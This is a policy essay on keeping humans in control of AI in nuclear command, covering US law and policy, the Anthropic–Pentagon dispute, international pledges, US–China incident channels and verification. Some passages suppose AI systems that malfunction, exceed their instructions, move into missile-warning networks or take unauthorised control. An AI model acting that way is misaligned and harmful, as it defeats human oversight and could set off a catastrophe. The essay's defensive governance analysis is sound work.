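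The Senate Armed Services Committee revived the idea in June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's draft defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027 would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. On 8 December the two chambers released new texts that still differed, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

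A separate Senate bill, S. 4113, uses a different verb. It would stop the Pentagon from using AI to "execute" a nuclear launch or detonation, according to CongressDocket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. A complete ban needs to cover both deciding and executing, because a ban on executing could still allow an AI to make the decision and a crew to carry it out, while a ban on deciding could allow a president to give the order and an AI to fire the missiles.

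The fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the directive's review process for an urgent military need (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean that a person decides to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The Senate draft would put the same phrase into law, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the draft does not specify what that judgment would involve. The June memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days.

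### What each wording would allow

Suppose the Pentagon buys an AI system that detects missile attacks and could connect it in any of four ways:

- **Aid to analysts.** Analysts see the AI's estimate beside the raw sensor readings and decide what to report.
- **Direct warning.** The AI sends its own attack warning to the president, and no analyst reviews it.
- **Automatic firing.** After the president orders a strike, the AI passes the order to missiles that launch without a crew.
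- **Automatic retaliation.** The president approves a response in peacetime, and the AI launches it on detecting an attack.

| Connection | 2021 recommendation | 2022 and 2026 policy | Section 1638 | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid to analysts | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Direct warning | Allowed | Not allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Automatic firing | Allowed | Not allowed | Against policy | Probably allowed |
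| Automatic retaliation | Unclear | Not allowed | Against policy | Probably forbidden |

Direct warning is the most realistic of the three uses that would worry a critic, because commanders already want AI to speed up warning. It could also mislead a president into ordering a strike because of a reflection from clouds. Only executive policy clearly rules it out, and a president can change that policy without asking Congress. A lawyer could argue that section 1638 also applies because an analyst's review is a nuclear safeguard, but the section's examples all concern weapons and orders.

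The automatic retaliation that Lowther and McGiffin propose might satisfy the 2021 recommendation, since the president would approve the response in advance. Section 1638 is stricter because it calls for human action when forces carry out the decision. The Senate draft would probably forbid automatic retaliation, since the AI would decide that an attack had begun and therefore when to fire. Requiring the president to decide after the warning would remove the doubt.

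### Limits set by suppliers

AI developers can also limit how the armed forces use their models. A developer can ban certain uses in its contract and train its model to refuse them. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also cut off a customer who breaks the terms. Such limits can take effect before Congress acts, and the developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. But the limits cover only that developer's products, and the developer may see little of what happens on a classified network.

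The Pentagon began opposing such terms in January 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. He wrote in a strategy memo of the same date, quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February and March, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered Claude off military systems. A supplier that wanted to keep its models out of nuclear targeting would face the same demand to drop its safeguards, although this dispute was not about nuclear command.

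Anthropic argued that today's models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a person, and that the government was punishing it for saying so. According to Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, the Pentagon's central point was that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. This raises a reasonable question about democracy, because voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's terms of use. Getto (2026), in *The Charge of the Silicon Brigade*, partly accepts that argument. He wants Congress to set the limits because he trusts neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley to do it alone.

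The courts have divided. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic, finding that the label was retaliation for the company's public criticism during contract talks and did not rest on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Her order blocked the label, the instruction to federal agencies to cut ties, and the pressure on military contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic, but it left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

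Anthropic had also brought what Fortune's *Judge* (2026) describes as a separate and narrower case in the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, the court upheld the supply-chain label, finding "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was weighing its options. Anthropic had won against the wider campaign but lost over the label. Neither ruling required the Pentagon to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms.

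Government policy has moved further against limits set by suppliers. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report them to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. Officials might even object to a model trained to refuse to plan nuclear strikes, because the refusal would prevent one use of the system.

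The Pentagon's argument about dependence is especially strong in nuclear command. If a warning centre relied on software that a company could switch off, the company's staff, or an intruder in its network, could blind the centre during a crisis. But this argument applies only to software that a company can still control remotely after the Pentagon has installed it. A company that refuses beforehand to sell its model for nuclear targeting does not create this danger, because the Pentagon knows from the start that it needs another tool.

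The main weakness of supplier limits is that the Pentagon could usually find a substitute for a company that refused. It could buy from a competitor, adapt an open model or build its own, and the June memorandum provides for all three. One company's refusal would therefore delay a use more often than prevent it. If all the leading developers refused the same use, the delay would be longer, but each would know that a rival could win the contract by dropping its refusal.

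A supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" agrees to every nuclear use the law allows, including direct warning to the president. If Congress prohibited a use, the phrase would no longer cover it, and no company would have to confront the Pentagon alone.

### Statute or policy

The 2024 framework shows how fragile a policy can be. It lasted less than 20 months and ended without any public debate about its nuclear rule. Repealing a statute would have required a vote in both chambers. Congress has already used defence authorisation acts to ban technology, including telecommunications equipment from Huawei and, in the fiscal 2026 act, AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A launch ban also looks politically easy to support, since the Republican majority on the Senate committee accepted one in a bill that otherwise urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI.

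The argument for setting the limit through policy rather than statute is that statutes become outdated and are hard to correct. The fiscal 2026 act, for example, requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year. A nuclear warning tool might have only a few dozen users and so fall outside the requirement. A broad ban could cover too much. Getto would keep AI out of nuclear command entirely, which would exclude even software that only looks for broken sensors. Officials with access to classified details can define such limits more precisely than Congress can, and revise them when the technology changes.

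Some lawyers would argue that Congress cannot dictate how a president fights a nuclear war, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. A spending ban partly avoids this objection because it restricts what the Pentagon may build without limiting the president's choices in a crisis.

Congress should put the few rules that should not change into statute and leave the technical detail to policy. It could forbid spending on any system in which an AI output can start, authorise or transmit a nuclear attack unless a person has authorised that attack after learning of the event that prompted it. This would forbid automatic retaliation but still allow automatic firing once the president had ordered a strike, so Congress should also require a crew to carry out every launch order. Neither rule needs a waiver. A third rule could require that, before a warning of nuclear attack reaches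 the president, an officer review at least one source that no AI has processed. This rule might need a waiver, for example if an enemy had destroyed the independent sensors, but the Pentagon should have to report each waiver to Congress, as it now does for autonomous weapons.

Pentagon policy could then specify which models, tests and error rates are acceptable, and officials could revise it every year. Someone would still have to check compliance. The Senate draft assigns much of the testing of autonomous weapons and military AI to the Pentagon's operational test office, but the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

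## Agreeing the limit between states and checking that it is kept

An act of Congress binds only American forces, but a false alarm in Moscow or Beijing could also start a nuclear war. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly supported human control of nuclear weapons, in what the Arms Control Association calls a "broad but loose consensus". They have not agreed on what human control requires, and none of them can check whether the others practise it.

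### What each state has said

The quotations below come from the Arms Control Association's survey of official statements, which it last reviewed in July 2026. The last column gives the main question each wording leaves open.

| State | Date | Wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France | August 2022 | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Each government decides which actions are "critical" |
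| Britain | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Software could still shape what political leaders see |
| United States | May 2026 | A human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions | One person at the end of an automated chain might be enough |
| China, jointly with the United States | November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No mention of warning, analysis or advice |
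| China | November 2025 | "all relevant weapons systems are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" | Sensors and analysis software may not count as "relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | No list of the steps that need a person |
| India | February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | No definition of "decisions" or "control" |
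| Pakistan | Reply to a UN resolution of December 2024 | Supports "meaningful human control" over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it | A principle, with no account of Pakistan's own procedures |
| Israel and North Korea | – | None in the survey | No promise to hold them to |

Pakistan has gone further than India, China or Russia by endorsing a 2024 summit document that repeats the key words of the 2022 Western pledge, including "informing". On paper, it therefore accepts that human control extends to warning and advice.

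Russia's wording is the hardest to test, because people could play a "decisive role" even in a system like Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", as long as officers in a bunker took the last step. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, Russia called human control over AI weapons "an important constraint". But it opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements, along with "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Engineers would need to test for those four properties to find out whether a person could control a system.

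China's 2025 white paper on arms control also calls for people to take "ultimate responsibility". This is a weaker requirement than human control, since a leader can be responsible for a strike that software launched.

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a pledge about them without admitting that they exist. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law runs counter to such a pledge because it provides for an automatic strike if an attack endangers the country's command system.

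### How the same words come to mean different things

Governments borrowed much of this vocabulary from talks on autonomous weapons such as armed drones, where they also disagreed about it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that each country has its own understanding of human control. One may equate it with a human in the loop, another with a human on the loop. If a warning system alerts the head of government unless an officer cancels the alert within 30 seconds, a government that accepts a human on the loop could call this human control, but one that insists on a human in the loop could not, because the alert goes out if the officer does nothing.

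The United States and China do not even define "nuclear command, control and communications" (NC3) the same way. According to Su and colleagues, the term in China refers mainly to the software and applications of the technical systems used for command and control. The American definition covers the whole infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision-making and directing forces. If the two countries agreed to limit AI in NC3, an American model that searched satellite images for missile launches would clearly fall under the agreement, but China might classify a similar model as an intelligence tool and leave it out. Both could believe they were complying, and if American spies discovered the Chinese model, the United States might accuse China of cheating.

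The two sides may also fear different mistakes. Most Western discussion focuses on false alarms, but Su and colleagues point out that fear of missing a stealthy, precise attack can push a state to adopt AI faster. A government with that fear might see warning software as protection against a surprise strike. It could sincerely promise human control over nuclear decisions while automating more of the work that leads up to them.

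Vague wording makes it easier for governments to sign. If either side had demanded precise definitions in 2024, there might have been no Biden–Xi statement. But vague wording leaves the disagreement unresolved, and it is likely to surface in a crisis, when each side is trying to work out what the other's machines can do.

Questions about particular functions would get around some of the trouble with abstract terms. Each state could answer yes or no to questions such as these:

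- Can an attack warning reach the head of government before a person has examined data that no AI has processed?
- Can the system send a launch order if nobody acts?
- Do leaders know which parts of a briefing came from AI?

The answers might be false, but they would at least show the differences that the term "meaningful human control" hides. They also correspond to the minimum that the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) sets, which is that leaders must be able to recognise, challenge and disregard an AI-generated assessment.

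### Summits, resolutions and a call for a treaty

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The second summit, held in Seoul in 2024, produced the "Blueprint for Action", whose sentence on "informing and executing" nuclear decisions is the best multilateral wording on nuclear command so far. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France endorsed the Blueprint. China attended the summit but did not endorse it. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed the final declaration. China did not sign, and neither did the United States, despite having endorsed the Blueprint.

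In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and to affirm this in published policy. Roughly 115 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia.

Those two votes are poor evidence that either government wants automated launch, since both claim to keep people in control. Nuclear-armed states often resist attempts by the Assembly's non-nuclear majority to set terms for their arsenals, and a published policy would give that majority a standard to judge them by. Still, the vote showed a limit to the consensus, because Washington was willing to make a promise in its own words but opposed other states' request for a similar one. Assembly resolutions do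 not bind states in any case.

Non-nuclear states can also raise the question through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it recognises five nuclear powers and obliges them to pursue disarmament. Members review the treaty at conferences about every five years, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed final document. Before the 2026 conference, the United States, Russia and France each addressed human control in a national report. The American and Russian sentences are in the table, and France referred to the 2022 pledge.

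These reports usefully put each government on record before the treaty's other members. But each government drafts its report alone, and the three did not have to reconcile their wording or explain how they would carry out what they stated. The treaty also leaves out four nuclear-armed states. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

Campaigners want a binding treaty. The Rome Declaration, adopted on 16 July 2026 by an assembly of more than 200 Nobel laureates, scientists, policymakers and religious leaders, calls for one that would ban the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that command, control and launch nuclear weapons. The word "reckless" would make negotiations difficult, since every government considers its own use of AI careful. A treaty would need to name the functions it forbids, as a good domestic law would.

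The declaration also calls on nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews of whether AI could manipulate their forces or take unauthorized control of them. The European Leadership Network particularly values this request because states can repeat the reviews as the technology changes. It thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but would take a long time, and it wants states to build confidence in the meantime. It proposes measures modeled on the Vienna Document, under which European and North American states exchange military information and announce large exercises in advance. An equivalent for AI could begin with voluntary exchanges on how each state keeps people in control, notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and a procedure for reporting AI incidents.

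The European Leadership Network wants the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to use their regular talks, the "P5 process", to work out a common approach to human control, communication about incidents, and the use of AI-generated assessments in warning systems. This would not require a new institution. The five would still have to bring in India and Pakistan later, and relations among them are so poor that even a shared agenda would be an achievement.

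The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has taken a broader approach. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the institute planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October, as part of a centre it had set up that summer. All five major nuclear powers have helped fund the centre. Robin Geiss, the institute's head, was vague about what the forum would do. A related project will produce voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI, and another will address how armed groups use the technology.

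Funding from rival governments is a good sign, because each can attend without seeming to give in to the others, but it does not commit them to any limit. A limit is hard to define partly because, as Geiss explained, AI is entering warning, intelligence and reconnaissance bit by bit, and "it's quite difficult to say at which point we're actually really losing control". His forum could help answer that question even if it never produced a treaty. For example, officials from several countries could go through the same hypothetical warning system and mark where each would require a person.

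### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

Talks between the United States and China have moved faster than those at the UN, partly because experts had prepared for them in unofficial talks. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. In September 2026, two participants published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Baptista and Chen (2026) describe the proposals for Reuters in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

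Melanie Sisson of Brookings argues that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on a rival country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack would struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposes explicit red lines that would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, because defensive programs on each side could react to one another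 faster than people could intervene.

Cyberattacks are a sensible place to start, since they are a more likely route to a nuclear crisis than a government handing its launch decision to a machine. But a rule about who may start an attack needs to specify how far the permission extends. An officer might authorise an AI agent to spy on a defence ministry's office network, and the agent might get from there into the missile-warning network without anyone having decided that it should. The rule should therefore require separate human approval for each target.

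The proposals, as Baptista and Chen describe them, would also let a person order an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command. A country that suddenly lost contact with its missile forces would be just as frightened if a human, rather than an AI, had ordered the attack. A mutual promise not to attack nuclear command networks at all would remove more of the danger. Military planners might resist it, because some of those networks also serve conventional forces that planners would want to disrupt in a war.

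Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Baptista and Chen report that both are wary of measures that could slow their own AI development. President Trump has warned that broad restraints could give China an advantage, while Beijing sees many US technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance.

### The September incident channel

Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month and agreed on two of the less demanding ideas, a dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House published the American account as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the Chinese government's text. The American text announces "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where the Chinese text has "AI incidents".

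"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for artificial intelligence. Elsewhere the term usually means AI far more capable than any person, so a lawyer could one day argue that the American text does not cover an ordinary image classifier. This is unlikely to cause trouble soon, because the two texts otherwise match closely and China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects the U.S. formulation", according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

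More seriously, neither passage defines an incident. The channel might cover a commercial AI agent that breaks into a foreign company, a military program that attacks a radar network, or both. The passages also don't mention nuclear weapons. The two governments agreed separately to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI incident affected nuclear forces, officials would need to know in advance whether to use the AI channel or the military one.

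According to China's account of the talks, Xi also proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). Both governments can discuss misuse more easily than their own military systems, because they can blame it on criminals and terrorists. Talks that begin with criminal hacking could still be worthwhile if they get the two sides used to exchanging technical details.

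### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The two presidents met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said both governments accepted that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", and added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

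China's account came from the state news agency Xinhua. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), 杨 and 王 (2026) report that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against the safety risks of AI, and ensure that it always remains under human control. The sentence follows remarks on drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud, and does not mention military operations. The account attributes the idea to Xi alone and does not mention AI in its summary of what both sides agreed.

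Neither Bessent's quoted remarks nor the Xinhua account mentioned nuclear weapons. A nuclear strike would surely count as a "major military operation", so Bessent's version implicitly covers a launch. It would not cover a false warning, because a warning does not itself launch anything. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word in the 2024 statement, because a commander who switched on an automated system in the morning would be involved in whatever it did that afternoon.

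| | Biden–Xi, November 2024 | Trump–Xi, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public evidence | A joint affirmation that both governments announced | One American official's account; a more general sentence from China |
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Major military operations of any kind |
| Human role | "Control" | Being "involved" |
| Nuclear weapons named | Yes | No |

The Shenzhen understanding would be the broader of the two if both governments put it in writing, because it would cover conventional strikes that could set off a nuclear crisis. For now it is less reliable, because it rests on a finance minister's television interview. The two accounts do not contradict each other. Diplomats often publish different parts of a conversation, and China may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported. But Beijing could also later deny making any promise about military AI without retracting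 any statement.

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The governments could do so in the action plan for "constructive strategic stability" that they agreed in Shenzhen to write, or at the presidents' next meeting, which Bessent expected in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A joint sentence that repeated the 2024 commitment and extended it to cover warning and advice would be more useful than a wider promise that only one side describes.

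A global agreement looks further away. At the same Shenzhen gathering, Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The American position allows a deal between two governments about military conduct, and the September channel shows that Trump will accept one. But it makes the treaty called for in the Rome Declaration very unlikely while he is in office.

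### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control has usually depended on objects that someone can see, count or measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* gives an example from the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had two missiles that looked the same, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring the neutrons, without opening the missiles.

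Inspectors have no comparable signal for AI. A computer looks the same from the outside whether it is running a harmless maintenance program or one that sends attack warnings. Staff can copy a model in minutes, hide the copy on a small drive and reinstall it once the inspectors have gone. They can also change a model's permissions so that it acts instead of advising. Inspectors could not rely on examining the model itself, because researchers cannot yet reliably predict how a neural network will behave from its internal structure.

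Missiles also change slowly enough that negotiators can spend years on a treaty and the weapon it covers will still exist when they finish. An agreement that described the AI models of 2024 would already be out of date, which is another reason to limit AI's functions and connections rather than types of model.

Inspectors could learn more about the connections, but only by seeing information that no nuclear power wants to share. To prove that no AI output can reach the launch network, a state would have to reveal how that network is laid out, where its links run and which people can stop an order. An enemy could use this information to cut the leadership off from its weapons. A state with a small arsenal would take the greatest risk, because a few well-aimed attacks on its command posts might leave it unable to retaliate.

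Some limits are easier to check than others.

| Limit | Evidence another state might see | How quickly a state could reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI may order a launch | A published rule, perhaps a staged exercise | Minutes, by changing permissions |
| No link between the warning and launch networks | The gap itself, if inspectors could enter the command post | Hours or days, by adding a connection |
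| No autonomous attacks on nuclear command networks | Traces in the victim's network after an attack | Immediately |
| Warheads stay in storage away from their missiles | Satellite images and visits to storage sites | Hours to weeks |

Storing warheads apart from missiles, the measure in the last row, offers some of the same protection as a limit on AI, though it does not restrict AI itself. If crews have to fetch warheads and mount them, no software error can lead to a launch within minutes, and satellites may detect the preparations. The European Leadership Network recommends de-alerting, which means taking steps to lengthen the time before a launch, because it reduces the pressure to act on a warning. China, India and Pakistan long kept most of their warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. The United States and Russia have resisted de-alerting their land-based missiles, partly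 because an enemy might strike while crews were preparing them. Separate storage also does not suit submarines on patrol, which carry their warheads with them.

Cryptography might help a little with checking software. A state could give its rival a "hash" of a program, a short string of characters calculated from the program's files. Any change to the files would almost certainly produce a different hash. Inspectors could recalculate the hash a year later to confirm that the program had not changed, without reading the code. They would still not know what the program did, or whether the state was running a different one elsewhere.

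### Promises that nobody can check

Some promises need less verification than others. The United States and China could agree, without inspections, to ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, because a state that cheated would gain little as long as the other side's forces could survive an attack. They would need more assurance of compliance before limiting AI used to find submarines.

In 1994 the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other, and the United States and China made the same promise in 1998. Neither promise could be verified from outside, and crews could reload the old targets in minutes or less. But if a missile had been launched by accident, having it aimed at the open ocean might have saved a city. Each state had its own reason to comply, because it would suffer the retaliation for an accidental strike. States would have the same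 reason to keep a promise not to let AI start a launch.

The 1972 ban on biological weapons shows how an agreed limit can fail. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union went on to build an enormous secret programme. Soviet leaders believed that the weapons might be useful and that the Americans were probably cheating too. A limit on AI in nuclear command could fail in the same way if generals came to believe that automated warning gave a real military advantage and suspected that their rivals already had it.

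Exchanging doctrine would reduce that suspicion somewhat. Each state could give the others a list of the nuclear functions from which it bars AI, those in which it allows AI only with human review, and the official responsible for each. A state could lie, but it would have to keep the lie consistent across budgets, training manuals and years of statements, any of which might leak. The list would also bind the state's own staff, who could cite it against a commander who wanted to ignore the limits.

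Demonstrations could make such a list more believable. Officers from one country might watch another's warning crew handle a simulated false alarm, in which the AI signals an attack and the crew rejects it using separate data. The visitors would learn that the procedure exists and that the crew knows it, but not whether crews follow it when nobody is watching. The hosts would probably use a mock control room to protect the real one. Such a visit would not amount to an inspection, but it might correct false beliefs, such as the belief that the other side has no separate data.

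### Whether anyone will answer the call

Hotlines require no verification beforehand. After an AI has done something alarming, one government can use a hotline to tell the other that it was an accident.

China's record on crisis communication is discouraging. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Chinese officials refused to take calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by Baptista and Chen, attributes this to the structure of the Chinese system, in which nobody wants to talk to the United States until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". By comparison, an intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, and an exchange between two cyber defence programs could be over in seconds.

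Baptista and Chen report that China handles AI in its Foreign Ministry's arms-control department, which also deals with nuclear weapons, while in Washington responsibility is spread across the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. If a Chinese official called about an AI agent in a missile-warning network, each American agency might assume that another was answering.

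Both governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on messages in advance. Duty officers without authority to discuss policy could have standing permission to confirm that a call had arrived and to send a short form giving the time, the network affected and whether the activity was continuing. The United States and the Soviet Union set up special centres in the late 1980s to exchange routine notices, such as announcements of missile tests, so staff on both sides used the link constantly. The European Leadership Network calls for regular tests of hotlines. If Chinese officers did not answer test calls in a quiet month, Washington would at least know not to rely on the channel in a crisis.

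The officials who answer a call also have to believe it. Suppose American officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be an accident or an attack, and that China would call to deny responsibility in 95% of accidents and, to gain time, in 80% of attacks. Such a call would raise the probability of an accident only from 50% to about 54%.

An offer that an attacker would be reluctant to make is much more informative. China could offer to identify the AI agent, explain how to block it and shut it down while the Americans watched. If China would do this in 70% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the offer would raise the probability of an accident from 50% to about 88%. These figures are invented, but the September channel should probably carry offers of this kind. Officials on both sides need to decide beforehand which technical details they could hand over within minutes, and developers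 have to build agents that someone can identify and stop.

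## Judging reports that North Korea and others are automating nuclear command

North Korea has joined none of the pledges to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, and no foreign inspector can enter its command posts. Outsiders learn about its military AI from state media, published laws and anonymous officers. Four questions help in judging such reports, whichever state they concern:

1. Who says so, and how could they know?
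2. Is it an order to make plans, a programme, a test or a working system?
3. Can the state build it?
4. Does it fit the state's doctrine?

In May 2026, for example, news outlets reported that North Korea's constitution now required an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy killed its leader, Kim Jong Un. Fox News' *North Korea updates constitution to require automatic nuclear strike* quoted an "updated provision" under which "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The quotation is genuine, but The News' *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* attributes it to North Korea's nuclear policy law. *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (Davenport, 2022) had quoted the same words more than three years earlier.

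The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates Article 89 of the constitution, on nuclear command, as giving command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, who is Kim. He "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to a state nuclear command organisation. Delegation gives the decision to other people, which is different from an automatic strike that nobody decides to launch.

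In May, outsiders had only a copy of the constitution that South Korea's government had obtained. North Korea posted the text in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) reports that the text confirms the earlier accounts, and *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) also describes it as strengthening Kim's authority over the nuclear forces.

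### The order to the Strategic Force

The report that most directly links AI to North Korean nuclear command comes from Daily NK, a Seoul-based news site with anonymous sources in North Korea and China. One unnamed source in the North Korean military said that on 2 August the General Staff ordered every service to plan "AI-based manned and unmanned multipurpose combat systems". The article doesn't give the year, but it says the Ninth Party Congress would be held the following year, and the congress met in February 2026, so the order dates from August 2025.

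The Strategic Force, which operates the country's nuclear missiles, had to develop a four-stage "leap" strategy to introduce AI-based unified systems for storing, operating and commanding nuclear weapons and launching nuclear counterattacks. The Army was to adopt AI command systems for its infantry and artillery, and the special forces were to plan drone assassinations. All the services had to report their plans by the end of September. The General Staff would review them in October and start trials in selected units on 1 December.

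A leak of this kind is plausible. According to the source, the order went over encrypted radio networks to the operations departments of every service, so many officers would have seen at least part of it. The report also names the bureau that issued the order and gives dates that an intelligence agency could check. But Daily NK does not say whether its source read the order or only heard about it, or which service the source belongs to. An infantry officer, for example, might describe the Army's instructions accurately but only repeat a rumour about the Strategic Force's.

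The report also doesn't specify what the AI would do, and it doesn't claim that AI would make the decision to launch. A "unified management system" for storage could be a database that records where each warhead is. A system for launching counterattacks could pass on Kim's order, recommend targets to him, or launch without his order.

On the second question, the report describes an order to make plans. The source added that lower-level commanders felt pressured by the short deadline. Officers who have eight weeks to write a plan for technology they do not have may well promise whatever their superiors want to hear. Evidence that a missile unit had begun trials would show that the work had moved beyond planning.

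Two other Daily NK reports make the order somewhat more believable. In one, the outlet describes a new department for electronic warfare and AI, under the same General Staff bureau, that was developing software to automate data analysis and operational planning. In the other, it reports that Kim signed an order to link reconnaissance satellites to the military's intelligence agency, with commands going automatically to the agency's units. Daily NK does not mention AI control of nuclear weapons in either report and relies on anonymous military sources for both, so they are not independent confirmation.

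Khang Vu, a political scientist at Boston College, writes in *North Korea's Risky Bet on Military AI* (The Diplomat, 2026) that the party congress formalised a plan for each service to modernise with AI. He lists the same five services as Daily NK, in the same sequence. He may have taken the list from its report, so his article shouldn't count as a second source for the order.

### What the party congress adopted

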